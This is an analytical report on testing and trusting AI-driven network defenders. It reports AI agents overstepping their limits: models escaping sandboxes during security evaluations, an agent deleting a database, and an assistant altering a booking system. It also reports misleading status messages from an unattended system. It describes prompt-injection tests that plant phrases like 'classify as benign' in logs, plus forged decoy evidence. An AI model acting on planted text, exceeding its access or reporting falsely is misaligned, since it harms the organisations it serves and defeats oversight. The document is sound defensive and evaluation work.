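The simplest failure is a missed attack. An intruder with a stolen password may do only what the password's owner does every day, or may work on a machine that sends no logs. Analysts miss such intrusions too, but a company that relies on software alone at night has nobody on shift who might become suspicious. The software raises no alert when it misses an attack, just as it raises none when the network is clean, so the company may first learn of the intrusion from a ransom note or a call from the police.

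A false positive does the most damage when it repeats. The payroll error that isolates 400 laptops is one mistake repeated 400 times. Software that counts alerts can interpret 400 alerts in a minute as a very fast attack, which may raise its confidence and trigger a harsher response.

An attacker can also cause the false positives. Many login services lock an account after several wrong passwords, so anyone who knows the staff's usernames can lock them all out. An automated defender adds more opportunities like this, because anyone who learns what makes it isolate a machine can imitate that trigger on one the company cannot spare. The threshold rule does not prevent this, because it leaves out the harm done by acting against a real attack. The attack is real and p is high, but the shutdown is the damage the attacker wanted. The defender's past precision is no guide either if nobody was trying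 to provoke it at the time.

Language-model agents have a further weakness that playbooks lack, which is that they may follow instructions planted by an intruder. The intruder writes some of the text that the agent reads as evidence, such as file names and email subject lines, and can use it to tell the agent, for example, to close the case as a drill. Developers train models to ignore such instructions, but nobody can guarantee that a model always will. It is safer to enforce limits outside the model, for example by having the tool that disables accounts block any request to disable an administrator's account.

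An intruder who takes over the defender gains more than he would from a stolen password. The defender needs an administrator's powers over most of the network, and the staff are used to seeing it use them. The intruder could exempt his program from detection, or use the containment commands to cut off the SOC. He could also falsify the defender's log, unless a copy goes to a separate system that the defender cannot alter.

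### Agents that exceeded their task in 2026

An agent may also do harm without any intruder, by reaching its goal in a way its owner would have forbidden. Several cases came to light in 2026, though none involved an agent defending a live network.

- In July OpenAI disclosed that models in its internal cyber evaluations had bypassed the controls that kept them off the internet. They compromised parts of OpenAI's own research systems and of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, according to TechRadar's *When AI finds the path you didn’t know existed*.
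- Anthropic identified three incidents in which its Claude models reached the internet during security evaluations and gained unauthorised access to real organisations, TechRadar adds.
- An AI assistant in Australia altered a gym's booking system to reserve classes earlier than the rules allowed. It also removed another customer from a waiting list and could not undo this, according to ASD (2026), the Australian government's cyber agency.
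- At the company PocketOS, an agent that was trying to fix an apparent configuration fault wiped the customer database and its backups in nine seconds. Michael Vallas, who works for the security firm Goldilock Secure, writes that it had found a credential with excessive permissions in an unrelated file.

The first two cases come from tests of the models' ability to attack, so they are weak evidence of how a defensive agent would behave. The PocketOS case is more relevant, because an automated defender also repairs faults and holds powerful credentials. In some of the security evaluations, the models' instructions described a closed simulation, but a configuration error gave the models access to the internet. An organisation that relies on written instructions to limit its defender could make the same mistake.

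### Automated systems that react to each other

Two programs can each work as designed and still do harm together. Suppose the manufacturer's defender disables the clerk's account, and a personnel program restores it every hour because she is still an employee. Or suppose the defender isolates a server because its traffic looks suspicious, and another program moves the work to a second server. The second server's traffic then looks suspicious, so the defender isolates it too.

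Something like the second case happened to Microsoft on 12 November 2026, though no security product was involved. An automated system had moved traffic from Teams, the company's meeting service, onto gateway servers that also handled email. The added load triggered a hidden defect, and some of the servers stopped responding. The traffic software then redirected connections to the servers that still worked and overloaded them too. At the worst point, more than 80% of the gateway servers in North America were unresponsive, according to El Cronista's *Microsoft explains, step by step, how its major global outage happened* (2026). Redirection normally keeps a service running when a few machines fail, so reviewers who examined the traffic software alone would probably have approved it.

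### How the CrowdStrike update passed its checks

On 19 July 2024, an update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. That was less than 1% of all Windows machines, according to Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024), but many of them ran critical services. CrowdStrike's Falcon product installs a program called a sensor on each computer to detect and block attacks. The company's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) and *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) explain what went wrong.

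CrowdStrike updated the sensor in two ways. New code and AI models came with new versions of the sensor, which CrowdStrike tried on its own machines and then on early adopters before releasing them to everyone. Customers could also choose to stay one or two versions behind. Patterns for recognising new attack methods came in small data files, which CrowdStrike did not release in stages. It issued 10 to 12 of these updates a day, according to InformationWeek's *What Did We Learn From CrowdStrike’s Congressional Hearing?*.

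In February 2024 version 7.11 introduced a new type of pattern, for attacks that misuse the channels through which Windows programs exchange data. Its definition listed 21 fields, but the sensor's code supplied only 20 values. The mismatch had no effect at first because the early patterns all had a wildcard, which accepts anything, in the 21st field, so the sensor never tried to read the missing value.

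| Check | Why it did not stop the update |
|---|---|
| Twelve automated test cases during development | Every test pattern had a wildcard in the 21st field |
| Stress test on 5 March | The test pattern matched any possible value |
| Four patterns in live use from March and April | All had the wildcard, and all worked |
| Content Validator on 19 July | It checked the new patterns against the definition, which listed 21 fields |
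| Trial of each new pattern in the sensor's own interpreter | CrowdStrike did not require one |
| Release to a few customers first | CrowdStrike did not do this for pattern files |

At 04:09 UTC on 19 July CrowdStrike released two more patterns, one of which required a particular value in the 21st field. When Windows next notified the sensor of the relevant activity, the sensor looked for a 21st value in a list of 20. The code did not check the length of the list, so it read past the end, treated what it found there as a memory address and tried to use it. Such an error in an ordinary program normally closes only that program, but the sensor's driver ran in the kernel, the core of the operating system, so Windows itself crashed.

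Andy Ellis, a partner at the investment firm YL Ventures, calls this a "double-parser hazard" in SC Media's *AT&T outage blocked more than 25,000 emergency calls, says FCC*. The program that checked the file and the program that used it interpreted it differently, so passing the check did not ensure that the file would work. CrowdStrike says it released the patterns based on the March test, its trust in the validator and the earlier successes. The validator had been in use for more than ten years.

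### Spread and repair

CrowdStrike withdrew the file at 05:27 UTC, 78 minutes after releasing it. Computers that came online later were safe, but the withdrawal did not fix those that had already crashed. The driver loads early in start-up, so a computer could crash again before it downloaded the corrected file. Each machine had to be started in safe mode, which loads only the essentials of Windows, so that the faulty file could be deleted, GeekWire reported. Staff had to do this by hand on every computer unless administrators could automate it, according to TechRadar's *Microsoft believes 8.5 million devices were affected by CrowdStrike update outage*.

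By 24 July, the number of CrowdStrike's Windows sensors online was more than 97% of what it had been the week before the update, and by 29 July it was about 99%, according to CrowdStrike's *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024). The number normally varies by about 1% from week to week. Because these percentages cover all the company's Windows sensors, including those that never crashed, they overstate how quickly the affected machines recovered.

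Menn reports in *Congress grills CrowdStrike about multibillion-dollar July outage* that the outage shut down emergency call centres and disrupted hospitals and airlines. The insurer Parametrix estimated that Fortune 500 companies lost $5.4 billion.

CrowdStrike developed a check for the mismatch on the day of the outage and put it into its build tools on 27 July. It added the missing length check on 25 July and promised customers that check by 9 August and a corrected validator by 19 August. The company also began to test every new pattern, release patterns to a small group first and then to progressively larger groups, and let customers choose when and where to accept them.

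It was possible to limit the damage without foreseeing the missing 21st value. An analyst could have written "a pattern file crashes the driver" in the first column of a failure table. The effect would be that the computer does not start, and the reach would be every customer online at the time. That effect and reach justify a staged release, whatever causes the crash.

### What faulty updates show about defenders

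The antivirus company McAfee had a similar accident on 21 April 2010. A routine update caused its program to misidentify svchost.exe, a file Windows XP needs to run, as a virus and quarantine it. Computers restarted repeatedly or lost their network connections, and technicians again had to repair many of them by hand. McAfee's software acted on a false positive on many computers, whereas CrowdStrike's sensor crashed while it was still evaluating the pattern.

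Both accidents were caused by faulty updates rather than AI decisions. CrowdStrike says its pattern files are separate from its AI detection. The accidents therefore show what can happen when software with a defender's powers goes wrong, but not how well an AI model judges alerts.

Both products had enough privilege to stop Windows from working, so a small error disabled the whole computer. In each case, the same file also went to a great many customers in a short time. PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Press CrowdStrike on July Failure, AI Dangers During House Hearing* reports that 538 of the Fortune 1000 were CrowdStrike customers. Redundancy gave little protection, because a hospital with a spare server could have lost both servers if both ran the sensor. The hospital would have been safer if the spare had used a different product or received its updates a day later.

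An automated defender that can isolate any machine has power comparable to that of software in the kernel, even if it runs outside the kernel. Its rules, models and instructions often change faster than its code. Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2025) describes two outages that such changes caused in late 2025 on the company's network, which carries traffic for many websites. On 18 November, an automatic update to the system that identifies bots led to about two hours and ten minutes of serious failures. On 5 December, a hasty change to protect customers from a newly found flaw cut off 28% of the applications behind the network for about 25 minutes.

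In both cases Cloudflare had sent a configuration change to its data centres around the world at once, although it released software in controlled stages. CrowdStrike had also treated data updates differently from code. This distinction is a poor guide to risk, because a data file can change what a program does as much as new code can.

### Hurried patches and the outages of November 2026

Seven major systems failed from 12 to 17 November 2026, mostly in the United States, according to The Indian Express' *US security communications network goes down, ‘code orange’ issued*. Many people suspected that organisations were breaking their own systems by rushing to install patches for flaws that AI had found. Experts and US officials thought hurried patching was probably a major factor, according to a Reuters report in The Business Times, *Surge in software patches likely behind recent tech outages,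 experts say* (2026). Microsoft's security release that month addressed 1,235 vulnerabilities, compared with 63 a year earlier, according to Observer's *Why Major Technology Systems Keep Experiencing Outages, and What Leaders Should Do* (2026).

The clearest support comes from the National Security Agency, whose classified network failed on 17 November. Khaleej Times' *Tech outage wave reaches US government; Trump says all is 'fine'* (2026) reports that Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, blamed the failure on patches meant to fix a flaw in PHP, a programming language that many websites use. The agency mentioned only routine maintenance. According to The Vanguard USA's *DNI Clayton* (2026), unnamed sources told two trade publications that Clayton's remarks were broadly correct, but one of the publications could not establish whether AI had found the flaw.

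The explanation does not fit the Microsoft and air-traffic failures well. Microsoft's defect came from a fix, but the company had rolled out that fix gradually from July and saw no problem for more than three months. Its load tests used weaker hardware with fewer processor cores, on which the defect was less severe, according to ITPro's *Microsoft 365 outage* (2026). A staged release would have limited the damage in the CrowdStrike case, but Microsoft's staged release did not reveal the defect because the conditions that triggered it had not yet occurred.

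The Federal Aviation Administration stopped departures nationwide on 13 November after a technician from the contractor L3Harris had trouble installing a router in Arkansas. The agency's head told Congress on 1 December, "We had a bad installation," according to Travel Noire's *FAA Reveals How A Technology Failure In Arkansas Grounded Flights Nationwide* (2026). L3Harris blamed an incompatibility between two types of router. The secretary of transportation said technicians had done such work thousands of times without this problem, according to MeriTalk's *FAA Investigates Cause of Nationwide Ground Stop*.

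The cause of the bank outages remains unclear. JPMorgan Chase had a software problem on 16 November, which the head of the national bank regulator called "an isolated incident", according to Khaleej Times' *Surge in software patches likely behind recent tech outages* (2026). The Cato Institute, a think tank, attributes the banks' trouble to rapid patching. The news reports cite unnamed people who described a backlog of patches at a bank, but do not link a particular patch to the outage. An analysis by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, found no public evidence that patches for AI-found flaws had caused all the incidents, according to Inc. Russia.

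Clayton told Congress that the outages were separate events and not a coordinated attack. The official explanation for one of them is a security patch, though nobody has shown that an AI system chose or installed it. But hurried patching carries the same risk whoever installs the patch. Yuval Itzchakov, co-founder of a company that sells automated attack testing, told Reuters that emergency patches now enter core systems within hours, often without full testing. An automated defender could cut those hours to minutes. By VulnCheck's count, researchers had published about 100,000 flaws in 2026, and attackers were known to have exploited 1,363 of them. Some exploitation goes unseen, but a defender that installed every patch immediately would risk outages mostly to fix flaws that nobody is known to be attacking.

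## Testing a defender before it acts on a live network

A failure table lists what a defender might do wrong, but measuring how often it does so requires tests. The tests in which mistakes are harmless are also the least realistic. Developers usually start with a simulation, where the network exists only as numbers in a program. An emulated network is more realistic because it runs real operating systems on virtual machines. A cyber range adds simulated staff and a human or automated attacker. An organisation can also replay its own recorded incidents, or use shadow mode, in which the defender works on live data and records what it would have done without acting. Both methods use real data, but the defender's choices have no effect, so neither can show what its actions would break.

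### A simulated network: CybORG and the CAGE challenges

CybORG is a widely used simulation for training defenders. A research partnership of Britain, the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand used it to build a series of public competitions called the CAGE challenges. Kiely, Bowman and colleagues set out the rules of the second challenge in *On Autonomous Agents in a Cyber Defence Environment* (2023). The simulated network has thirteen computers that support a factory, including office machines, the servers they rely on, and machines that run the factory's operations. The attacker starts with full control of one office machine, which the defender cannot take back, and tries to reach the operational server and disrupt it.

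According to *Beyond Rewards in Reinforcement Learning for Cyber Defence* (2026), the defender receives 52 bits at each step, four for each computer, which describe the computer's state and any sign of the attacker. It then chooses one of 145 actions by the organisers' count (Lohn and colleagues gave 158). It can do nothing, scan the whole network, or take one of eleven actions on any of the 13 computers: analyse it closely, set up one of eight kinds of decoy service, or use Remove or Restore. Remove expels an attacker who has not yet gained full control of the machine. Restore works even after that, because it returns the machine to a clean state.

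The defender's score at each step is

−0.1 × (H − 1) − S − R − 10 × I

H and S are the numbers of ordinary computers and servers that the attacker fully controls. R is 1 if the defender used Restore, and I is 1 if the attacker disrupted the operational server. The best possible score is zero. If the attacker controls three ordinary computers and one server, the defender loses 1.3 points a step. Restoring the server loses one point but prevents the loss of a point at every later step, so the defender makes it up almost immediately. Restoring an ordinary computer takes ten steps to recover the point, unless it also stops the attacker from spreading.

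Like the threshold rule, this formula balances damage against disruption, but it measures disruption crudely. Restore carries the same penalty on a clerk's computer as on the factory's main server, and Remove carries none, even when the defender uses it needlessly and often. A high score is therefore not evidence that staff could have kept working.

Participants submitted 18 defenders, and the organisers could evaluate 16 of them. They ran each defender for 1,000 episodes with every combination of three episode lengths and three scripted attackers. The B-line attacker knows the network and takes the shortest route, while Meander explores it methodically. The third attacker does nothing, which tests whether the defender recognises a quiet network. In 100-step episodes, the entry at the top of the organisers' table lost about 14 points against B-line and 17 against Meander, so on average it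 allowed fewer than two disruptions per episode. Some weaker entries lost about 30 points.

The top entry and several other strong ones used a hierarchical design, in which a selector identifies the attacker and hands control to a policy trained against that attacker. This works well when there are only two active attackers and the developers can train against both, but a real intruder may resemble neither. *Reward Shaping for Happier Autonomous Cyber Security Agents* (2023) reports that the best entries in the third challenge, which involved a network of drones, relied on hand-written rules.

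The simulation also had bugs. *CybORG++* (2024) reports that several of the defender's actions did not work as intended, and that only certain kinds of attack reliably triggered the penalty. A defender trained in it may have learned to exploit the bugs. *Building Better Environments for Autonomous Cyber Defence* (2026) warns that agents that exploit bugs can do very well in the simulator and behave unpredictably outside it. It adds that without simulated staff, a defender may learn to stop attacks by disrupting normal traffic. *Large Language Models are Autonomous Cyber Defenders* (2025) reports that the fourth challenge included simulated staff, who use the network and occasionally fall for a phishing message.

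### From simulation to running machines

*Building Better Environments* divides the gap between simulation and reality into two parts. One is the difference between the simulated network and a real one, and the other is the way designers turn the job of defence into a learning task. A more realistic network would not fix problems in the second part, such as a scoring rule that gives no penalty for using the Remove action.

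Saika, Du and Piplai (2026), in *Crossing the Cyber Divide*, moved trained agents between four platforms without retraining them. The agents performed as well as before when the platforms were closely matched, but in another case their win rate fell from 60.5% to 45.2%. These were attack agents, which can often try again after failing, whereas a defender that isolates the wrong server has already done harm.

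Better evidence on defenders comes from a Swedish study. In *A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents*, Nyberg, Sommestad and colleagues (2026) trained defenders in a simulator and then ran them in a cyber range with 37 virtual machines. An automated attacker had two hours to break in, and in some runs simulated staff sent emails and opened files. The defender checked for new events every 30 seconds and could shut down a machine or block its traffic to other parts of the network. Five people experienced in log analysis did the same job using a log dashboard and a simple form.

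Each run's score combined the damage from the attack with the disruption from the defence, weighted by each machine's importance. The table gives average scores from runs with simulated staff at work, and lower scores are better. The roaming attacker explored widely, while the direct attacker took the fastest route to the payroll server.

| Defender | Damage, roaming attacker | Disruption, roaming attacker | Total, roaming attacker | Total, direct attacker |
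|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10,875 | 0 | 10,875 | 2,883 |
| Fixed rule | 2,050 | 10,107 | 12,157 | 9,525 |
| Learned, without false signals in training | 1,815 | 12,456 | 14,270 | 13,205 |
| Learned, with false signals in training | 3,032 | 5,565 | 8,597 | 5,812 |
| People | 1,806 | 1,069 | 2,875 | 2,956 |

The people did little better than the programs at limiting damage. They won because they caused far less disruption, mostly by ignoring false alerts. Nyberg and colleagues conclude that learning beat the fixed rule, but only the defender trained with false alerts did so. Training with a false alert rate of 1% more than halved the disruption, even though the rate was about 3.3% on the range with staff at work.

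Doing nothing scored best against the direct attacker. The human defenders' average was slightly worse, but only three people faced that attacker and the difference is too small to mean much. The scoring weights favoured availability, and an organisation that cared more about stolen data would rank the defenders differently. Still, anyone who compares a new defender only with an older one could miss that both are worse than no defender at all.

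### How the British programme tested its defenders

In the British programme, Autonomous Resilient Cyber Defence, the defence company QinetiQ evaluated agents that three other firms had developed. It first tested them in a simulation called PrimAITE, then moved the best agent to PalisAIDE, a more realistic environment. The process had six phases, with repeated cycles of evaluation and refinement. QinetiQ scored the agents by how well the network's users could still achieve their mission objectives, a measure that military staff could interpret.

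QinetiQ measured the network with no attack and no defender, then under attack, and then with a defender trying to recover it. It also checked whether the defender did harm when there was no attack. Suppose users complete all their tasks with no attack and no defender, 40% under attack, and 80% under attack with a defender. If the defender's needless actions cut the figure to 95% when there is no attack, it gains 40 points during attacks and loses 5 the rest of the time. It is then worth using only if the network is under attack more than a ninth of the time.

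The move to PalisAIDE revealed differences in how the two environments were set up, and QinetiQ concluded that more varied training could make the agents more robust. It published no figures, so its account is more useful as a description of a test method than as evidence that the agents worked. QinetiQ also lists a framework for accepting or rejecting agents as future work.

Frazer-Nash's *ARCD Track 1 Newsletter* reports that one supplier put its defender on a close replica of a Royal Navy ship's control system. But as the programme approached its end in March 2025, it had not yet held its first exercise with human attackers. Most of its testing had therefore been against software, which is a serious gap for a defender that will face people.

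### Patches in the AI Cyber Challenge

Patching needs a different test because a patched program must still work as intended. The largest such test was the final of the AI Cyber Challenge, held in August 2025 by DARPA, the US military's research agency. Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026) analysed the final in *SoK*, using the organisers' records and the teams' code. Many of these researchers work at Georgia Tech, which was part of the winning team.

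Seven teams' systems ran for about 143 hours without human help. They examined 53 versions of real open-source programs, 48 of which counted towards the score, and the organisers had planted 63 flaws in them. A system could submit a patch, an input that triggered a flaw, or a verdict on another tool's warning, and it scored more points for linking these submissions correctly. A patch scored three times as many points as a triggering input.

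Together the teams found 54 of the planted flaws and patched 43, in 45 minutes on average, according to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025). DARPA says they patched 68% of the flaws they identified, but 43 is 68% of all 63 planted flaws and 80% of the 54 they found. DARPA also counts 18 real, unplanted flaws found and 11 patches for them, while Zhang and colleagues count 25 and say the teams patched 12.

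DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* puts the cost at about $152 per successful task. A correct verdict on a warning counted as a task, so a patch probably cost more. The teams spent $359,000 in total, about $8,300 for each planted flaw that at least one of them patched. The $8,300 overstates the cost of a single patch because the money also paid for the search for flaws and for duplicate patches from different teams.

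Most systems in the competition tested their own patches before submitting them. They rebuilt the program, ran the input that had triggered the flaw, and ran the project's existing tests. The organisers then tried each patch against the triggering inputs from every team. They also checked patches by hand after the competition, according to *PatchIsland* (2026).

### Why a patch that passes can still break a service

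The manual check caught wrong patches that the automatic tests had missed. Zhang and colleagues gave Claude Code, a general coding agent, the planted flaws and the inputs that triggered them. It produced 53 patches that passed every automatic test, but experts who read them found that 20 were wrong. With a simpler agent, 26 of 57 passing patches were wrong. The two highest-scoring teams did better, but 16% and 21% of their patches were still wrong. Another team had no wrong patches, perhaps partly because it tested each patched program with varied inputs for five minutes before submitting.

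Tests cover only the behaviour that someone thought to test. One patch stopped an image library from crashing but gave pictures the wrong colours at their edges. Another deleted an instruction that released memory, so the patched program can pass a test that lasts a few seconds but run out of memory after a week on a busy server. When a malicious file made a program loop forever, agents often just limited the number of repetitions. The program can then finish processing that file, but it may also stop halfway through a long, legitimate document.

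Other studies found the same kind of failure. *Why LLMs Fail* (2026) found that only 24.8% of language-model security patches were fully correct. In *Towards Demystifying and Repairing LLM-in-the-Loop Vulnerabilities* (2026), 11.3% to 24.8% of the failures were patches that fixed the flaw but broke normal functions. *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks* (2026) argues that a patch which blocks the known attack but damages a feature is worse than no patch, because it gives false assurance. That claim goes too far if criminals are already using the attack, but the risk of false assurance is a good reason to label such a patch as temporary.

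The long run also tested whether the systems could keep working unattended. Wireshark, one of the programs, needed about a terabyte of disk space, and Zhang and colleagues suspect that this stopped the second- and third-placed systems. On one group of challenges, the winning system kept sending status messages while doing no useful work, so an organisation that monitored only those messages would have thought it was protected.

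### Language models that investigate

*SecRespond* (2026) tested 23 language models on ten compromised cloud computers. Each model received a copy of the disk and the alerts from a security product, and had to report what had happened and propose repairs. The models reliably found the problems the alerts pointed to, but struggled to find intrusions that had raised no alert. No model found and fixed everything on any computer. The models only proposed repairs, so the experiment doesn't show whether they would take harmful actions.

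*Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026) tested whether an attacker could get a model to dismiss an alert by planting phrases such as "classify as benign" in log fields the attacker can write to. In the milder version, one model encountered the planted text in 13 cases and another in seven, and neither closed a case because of it. When the researchers filled every available field, one model closed one case because of the text and kept open three that it would otherwise have closed. The paper calls this a weak test because a real attacker would write something more plausible.

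### Language models that act

In *OpenSec*, Barnes (2026) had models defend against simulated intrusions. Each model read logs, alerts and emails, and could isolate a computer, block a domain or reset a user's account. Meanwhile, the intrusion advanced from a phishing email towards data theft, and some of the evidence contained planted instructions. Each model handled 40 incidents of up to 15 steps.

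| Model | Incidents with any containment | Incidents with at least one wrong containment | Average step of first containment |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 82.5% | 4.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 62.5% | 45% | 10.6 |
| Gemini 3 | 75% | 57.5% | 8.6 |
| DeepSeek 3.2 | 92.5% | 65% | 9.0 |

Barnes's "false-positive rates" for containment are the share of incidents in which a model contained something wrongly. Of the individual actions, about three in ten were wrong. The models identified the real threat whenever they acted, but they often contained innocent targets as well. Depending on the model, only 38% to 54% of containments came after the model had checked trusted evidence about the target.

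Under the threshold rule, being right seven times in ten would be more than enough to justify isolating an office laptop, but these incidents all contained a real attack. On a live network, where almost all alerts are harmless, a model that acts this readily would make far more mistakes. Claude's caution also had a drawback, since it never contained anything in 37.5% of incidents, and the scoring did not penalise this.

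Barnes had no human results for comparison, and all four models date from 2025, so newer ones may behave differently. The paper gives both 20 and 40 as the number of scenarios at this difficulty, so the 40 incidents may have been less varied than they appear. Even so, the experiment shows that a model can investigate an incident well but judge poorly when to act. The same weakness appeared in the Swedish test, which used quite different software.

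### Replaying incidents and running in shadow mode

In a replay, the defender receives the logs of a past incident in their original order, and its developers compare its choices with what investigators later established. *SIR-Bench* (2026) tests investigation in a similar way, with 794 cases based on 129 anonymised incident patterns. Its scoring presumes that nothing happened unless the agent finds concrete evidence beyond the alert, so repeating the alert earns no credit. An organisation that replays its own records should include ordinary days, especially awkward ones such as the day of the monthly payroll run.

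However, a recording cannot react to the defender. If the manufacturer's defender disables the clerk's account at 02:10, the intruder could no longer make the recorded 02:25 move in the same way, but the recording still shows the attack on an undefended network. The records also leave out any intrusion that nobody found.

In shadow mode, the SOC gives the defender a read-only account and the same live data its analysts receive. The defender records the time, target, intended action and evidence for every decision. Analysts should judge each case before they see the defender's verdict, which might sway them. They also need to examine a random sample of the events it ignored, because anything it missed won't be in its records. For each proposed action, someone then checks who was using the target at the time and what would have stopped working.

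Suppose the defender proposes to isolate 60 office laptops in one month and analysts agree with 12 of the proposals. Its precision is 20%, well above the 1% the threshold rule requires for a laptop. But if 45 of the 48 mistakes came in the same minute, during the payroll run, the defender would have stopped the whole office, and it should not act alone until somebody fixes the problem. Counting every proposal separately can also mislead. In shadow mode an attack continues after the defender proposes to contain it, so the defender may propose the same isolation twenty times. Analysts should count those proposals as one decision.

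A quiet month contains few real attacks, so the SOC should stage some harmless ones without warning the analysts who grade the defender's decisions. It also has to test the defender's commands on spare machines, because shadow mode doesn't carry them out and so can't show whether the login service ignores a request or another program reverses it. The SOC needs statistics to decide how many correct decisions are enough, and even a long run without errors in shadow mode justifies giving the defender only a little authority at first.

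### A pass list for leaving the laboratory

A defender should pass five tests in a cyber range before it may change anything on a live network. People who did not build the defender should run the tests, as in the British programme.

| Test | How to run it | What counts as a pass |
|---|---|---|
| An attacker who adapts | Give skilled people the defender's rules and the results of earlier rounds, and let them keep trying for several days | Total harm stays below the harm with no defender, and the attackers cannot push it past its limits |
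| Missing data | Cut off some logs and delay others without warning | The defender reports the gap and does not treat silence as proof of safety or of an attack |
| An unfamiliar network | Change the layout, computer names and software from those in training | Needless actions stay close to their earlier rate, or the defender hands over to a person |
| A failed tool | Make the login service report success without disabling the account, and fill the defender's disk | The defender notices, calls a person and does not try a more drastic action instead |
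| A decoy meant to provoke harm | Forge evidence that a vital server or a doctor's account belongs to the intruder | The defender leaves the target alone or asks for approval |

The decoy needs to be convincing. In Barnes's experiment, crude instructions rarely worked, but text that fitted the situation led models to act on planted details in 15% to 25% of incidents. Testers should forge the evidence itself, such as a login record that places the intruder on the payment server. Simply filtering out suspicious text is a poor defence because, as *StateFence* (2026) found, it can also remove real clues.

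A defender that sends every case to a person could pass most of these tests and still be useless. Testers should therefore include ordinary attacks that the defender has to contain in time without human help, and quiet periods in which it should do nothing.

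## How long a clean record must be

A defender that has passed its tests and run in shadow mode has begun to build a track record, meaning a count of its decisions and their outcomes under known conditions. If it has never done serious harm, that may be a reason to let it act alone, but how strong a reason depends on how many chances it had to do harm and how varied those chances were.

### What a run without errors proves

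An error is harmful if the organisation could not accept it as routine. At the manufacturer, isolating the file server on a working day would be harmful, but isolating one uninfected laptop would not. If every action has the same unknown chance e of a harmful error, independently of the others, the chance of n actions without a harmful error is (1 − e)^n. A defender that makes a harmful error once in 1,000 actions on average has about a 90% chance of completing its first 100 without one, so 100 clean actions are weak evidence that its error rate is any lower.

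To find an upper bound on e, look for the rate at which such a clean run would have had only a 5% chance of happening:

(1 − e)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − e). Since ln(0.05) is about −3 and ln(1 − e) is about −e for small e, the 95% upper bound on the error rate is about 3/n. After 300 clean actions the error rate could still plausibly be 1%, and after 3,000 it could be 0.1%.

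The table applies the exact formula to the error rates the threshold rule allowed for the payment server and the hospital controls, and to two stricter targets.

| Highest acceptable error rate | Clean actions needed | Time at 50 a day |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 (payment server) | 5 | Less than a day |
| 1 in 50 (hospital controls) | 149 | 3 days |
| 1 in 500 (hospital controls, if a mistake costs $50 million) | 1,497 | 30 days |
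| 1 in 10,000 | about 29,960 | about 600 days |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | about 3 million | 164 years |

If a hospital had one alarm a month that might require shutting down its control systems, 1,497 clean decisions would take 125 years. For a defender that takes small actions all day, 1 in 10,000 is a sensible target rate for errors that would stop the whole company. Showing that it meets this target takes 29,960 actions with no harmful errors, or about 47,400 with one.

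A clean record also predicts less than people expect. In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) calculated that if a program has run for a time t without failing, an observer with no prior knowledge of it should expect an even chance that it will run for another t without failing. After 600 clean days, such an observer would give the defender a 50% chance of another 600 clean days, and about a 62% chance of one more clean year.

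### Why pooled customers count for less

A vendor could collect 30,000 clean actions in 20 days by pooling thirty customers who each see 50 actions a day, but this record would be weaker evidence than the formula implies. The formula assumes that outcomes are independent, and actions at the same customer have a lot in common. If the defender handles the manufacturer's payroll program correctly in January, it probably will in February too, so the second month adds little evidence. It may still mishandle another customer's payroll program every time.

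Survey statisticians have a standard correction for such clusters. If n actions come in clusters of m, and r is the correlation between outcomes in the same cluster, the effective sample is

n / (1 + (m − 1) × r)

When r is 0, the actions are independent and all of them count. When r is 1, all the actions in a customer's cluster turn out the same way, so the cluster counts as one action. With 30,000 actions in clusters of 1,000 and r = 0.1, the effective sample is 30,000 / 100.9, or about 297. The upper bound on the error rate is then about 1%, about a hundred times higher than if the actions were independent. Even with r = 0.01, the 30,000 actions count as only about 2,730.

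The correction is approximate when there are no errors. Nobody can measure r from a clean record, because outcomes that never vary show no correlation, so someone has to judge it from what the cases share. Customers may also not be separate clusters. If they all receive the same update on the same morning, as they did with CrowdStrike's faulty file in 2024, they form one cluster for that kind of error, and adding customers adds no evidence.

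Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, give reasons to expect software failures to cluster. A program may receive a run of similar inputs that it handles badly, or a first failure may corrupt its internal state and cause more. They found that assuming test outcomes are independent is sometimes harmless and sometimes makes a reliability claim too optimistic. In some of their scenarios, a record with no failures justified less confidence than a record with a few. One explanation is that an unbroken run of successes may come from a long stretch of similar, easy conditions, while a few scattered failures show that outcomes vary from case to case.

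### The limits for safety-critical software

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) considered a system allowed to fail on only one 10-hour flight in a billion, the kind of target aviation sets for its most critical functions. Such a system fails about once in 10 billion hours. Testers would wait an average of more than 1.1 million years to see a single failure with one copy of the system, or 114 years with 10,000 copies running at once.

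Fixing faults as they appear does not shorten the wait enough. In Littlewood and Strigini's data from testing a command and control system, the total testing time grew almost twelvefold between the 40th failure and the 130th, but the estimated mean time to the next failure less than quadrupled. The faults that show up often are fixed first, and the rest are rarer and take longer to find. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running.

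Another option is to have one program check another, but this helps less if both tend to fail on the same cases. If each program errs once in 100 cases, independently of the other, both will err together once in 10,000. Butler and Finelli describe an experiment in which John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 separately written versions of one program on a million inputs. The versions failed on the same inputs far more often than independence would predict, probably because some inputs are hard for everyone. A second language model that approves the first one's isolations may well make the same mistakes, and in the worst case the pair would still err once in 100 cases.

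Butler and Finelli allow one exception, for systems that act rarely but can be tested quickly. If a program receives one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, testing time falls from over a million years to about sixteen months. An automated defender partly fits this exception, since it may act 50 times a day, whereas a flight-control computer handles ten or more inputs a second. A laboratory could stage 30,000 decisions in far less than the 600 days they would take in live operation. Testers would still need to know the right answer in each case, and the staged cases would have to resemble those on the live network.

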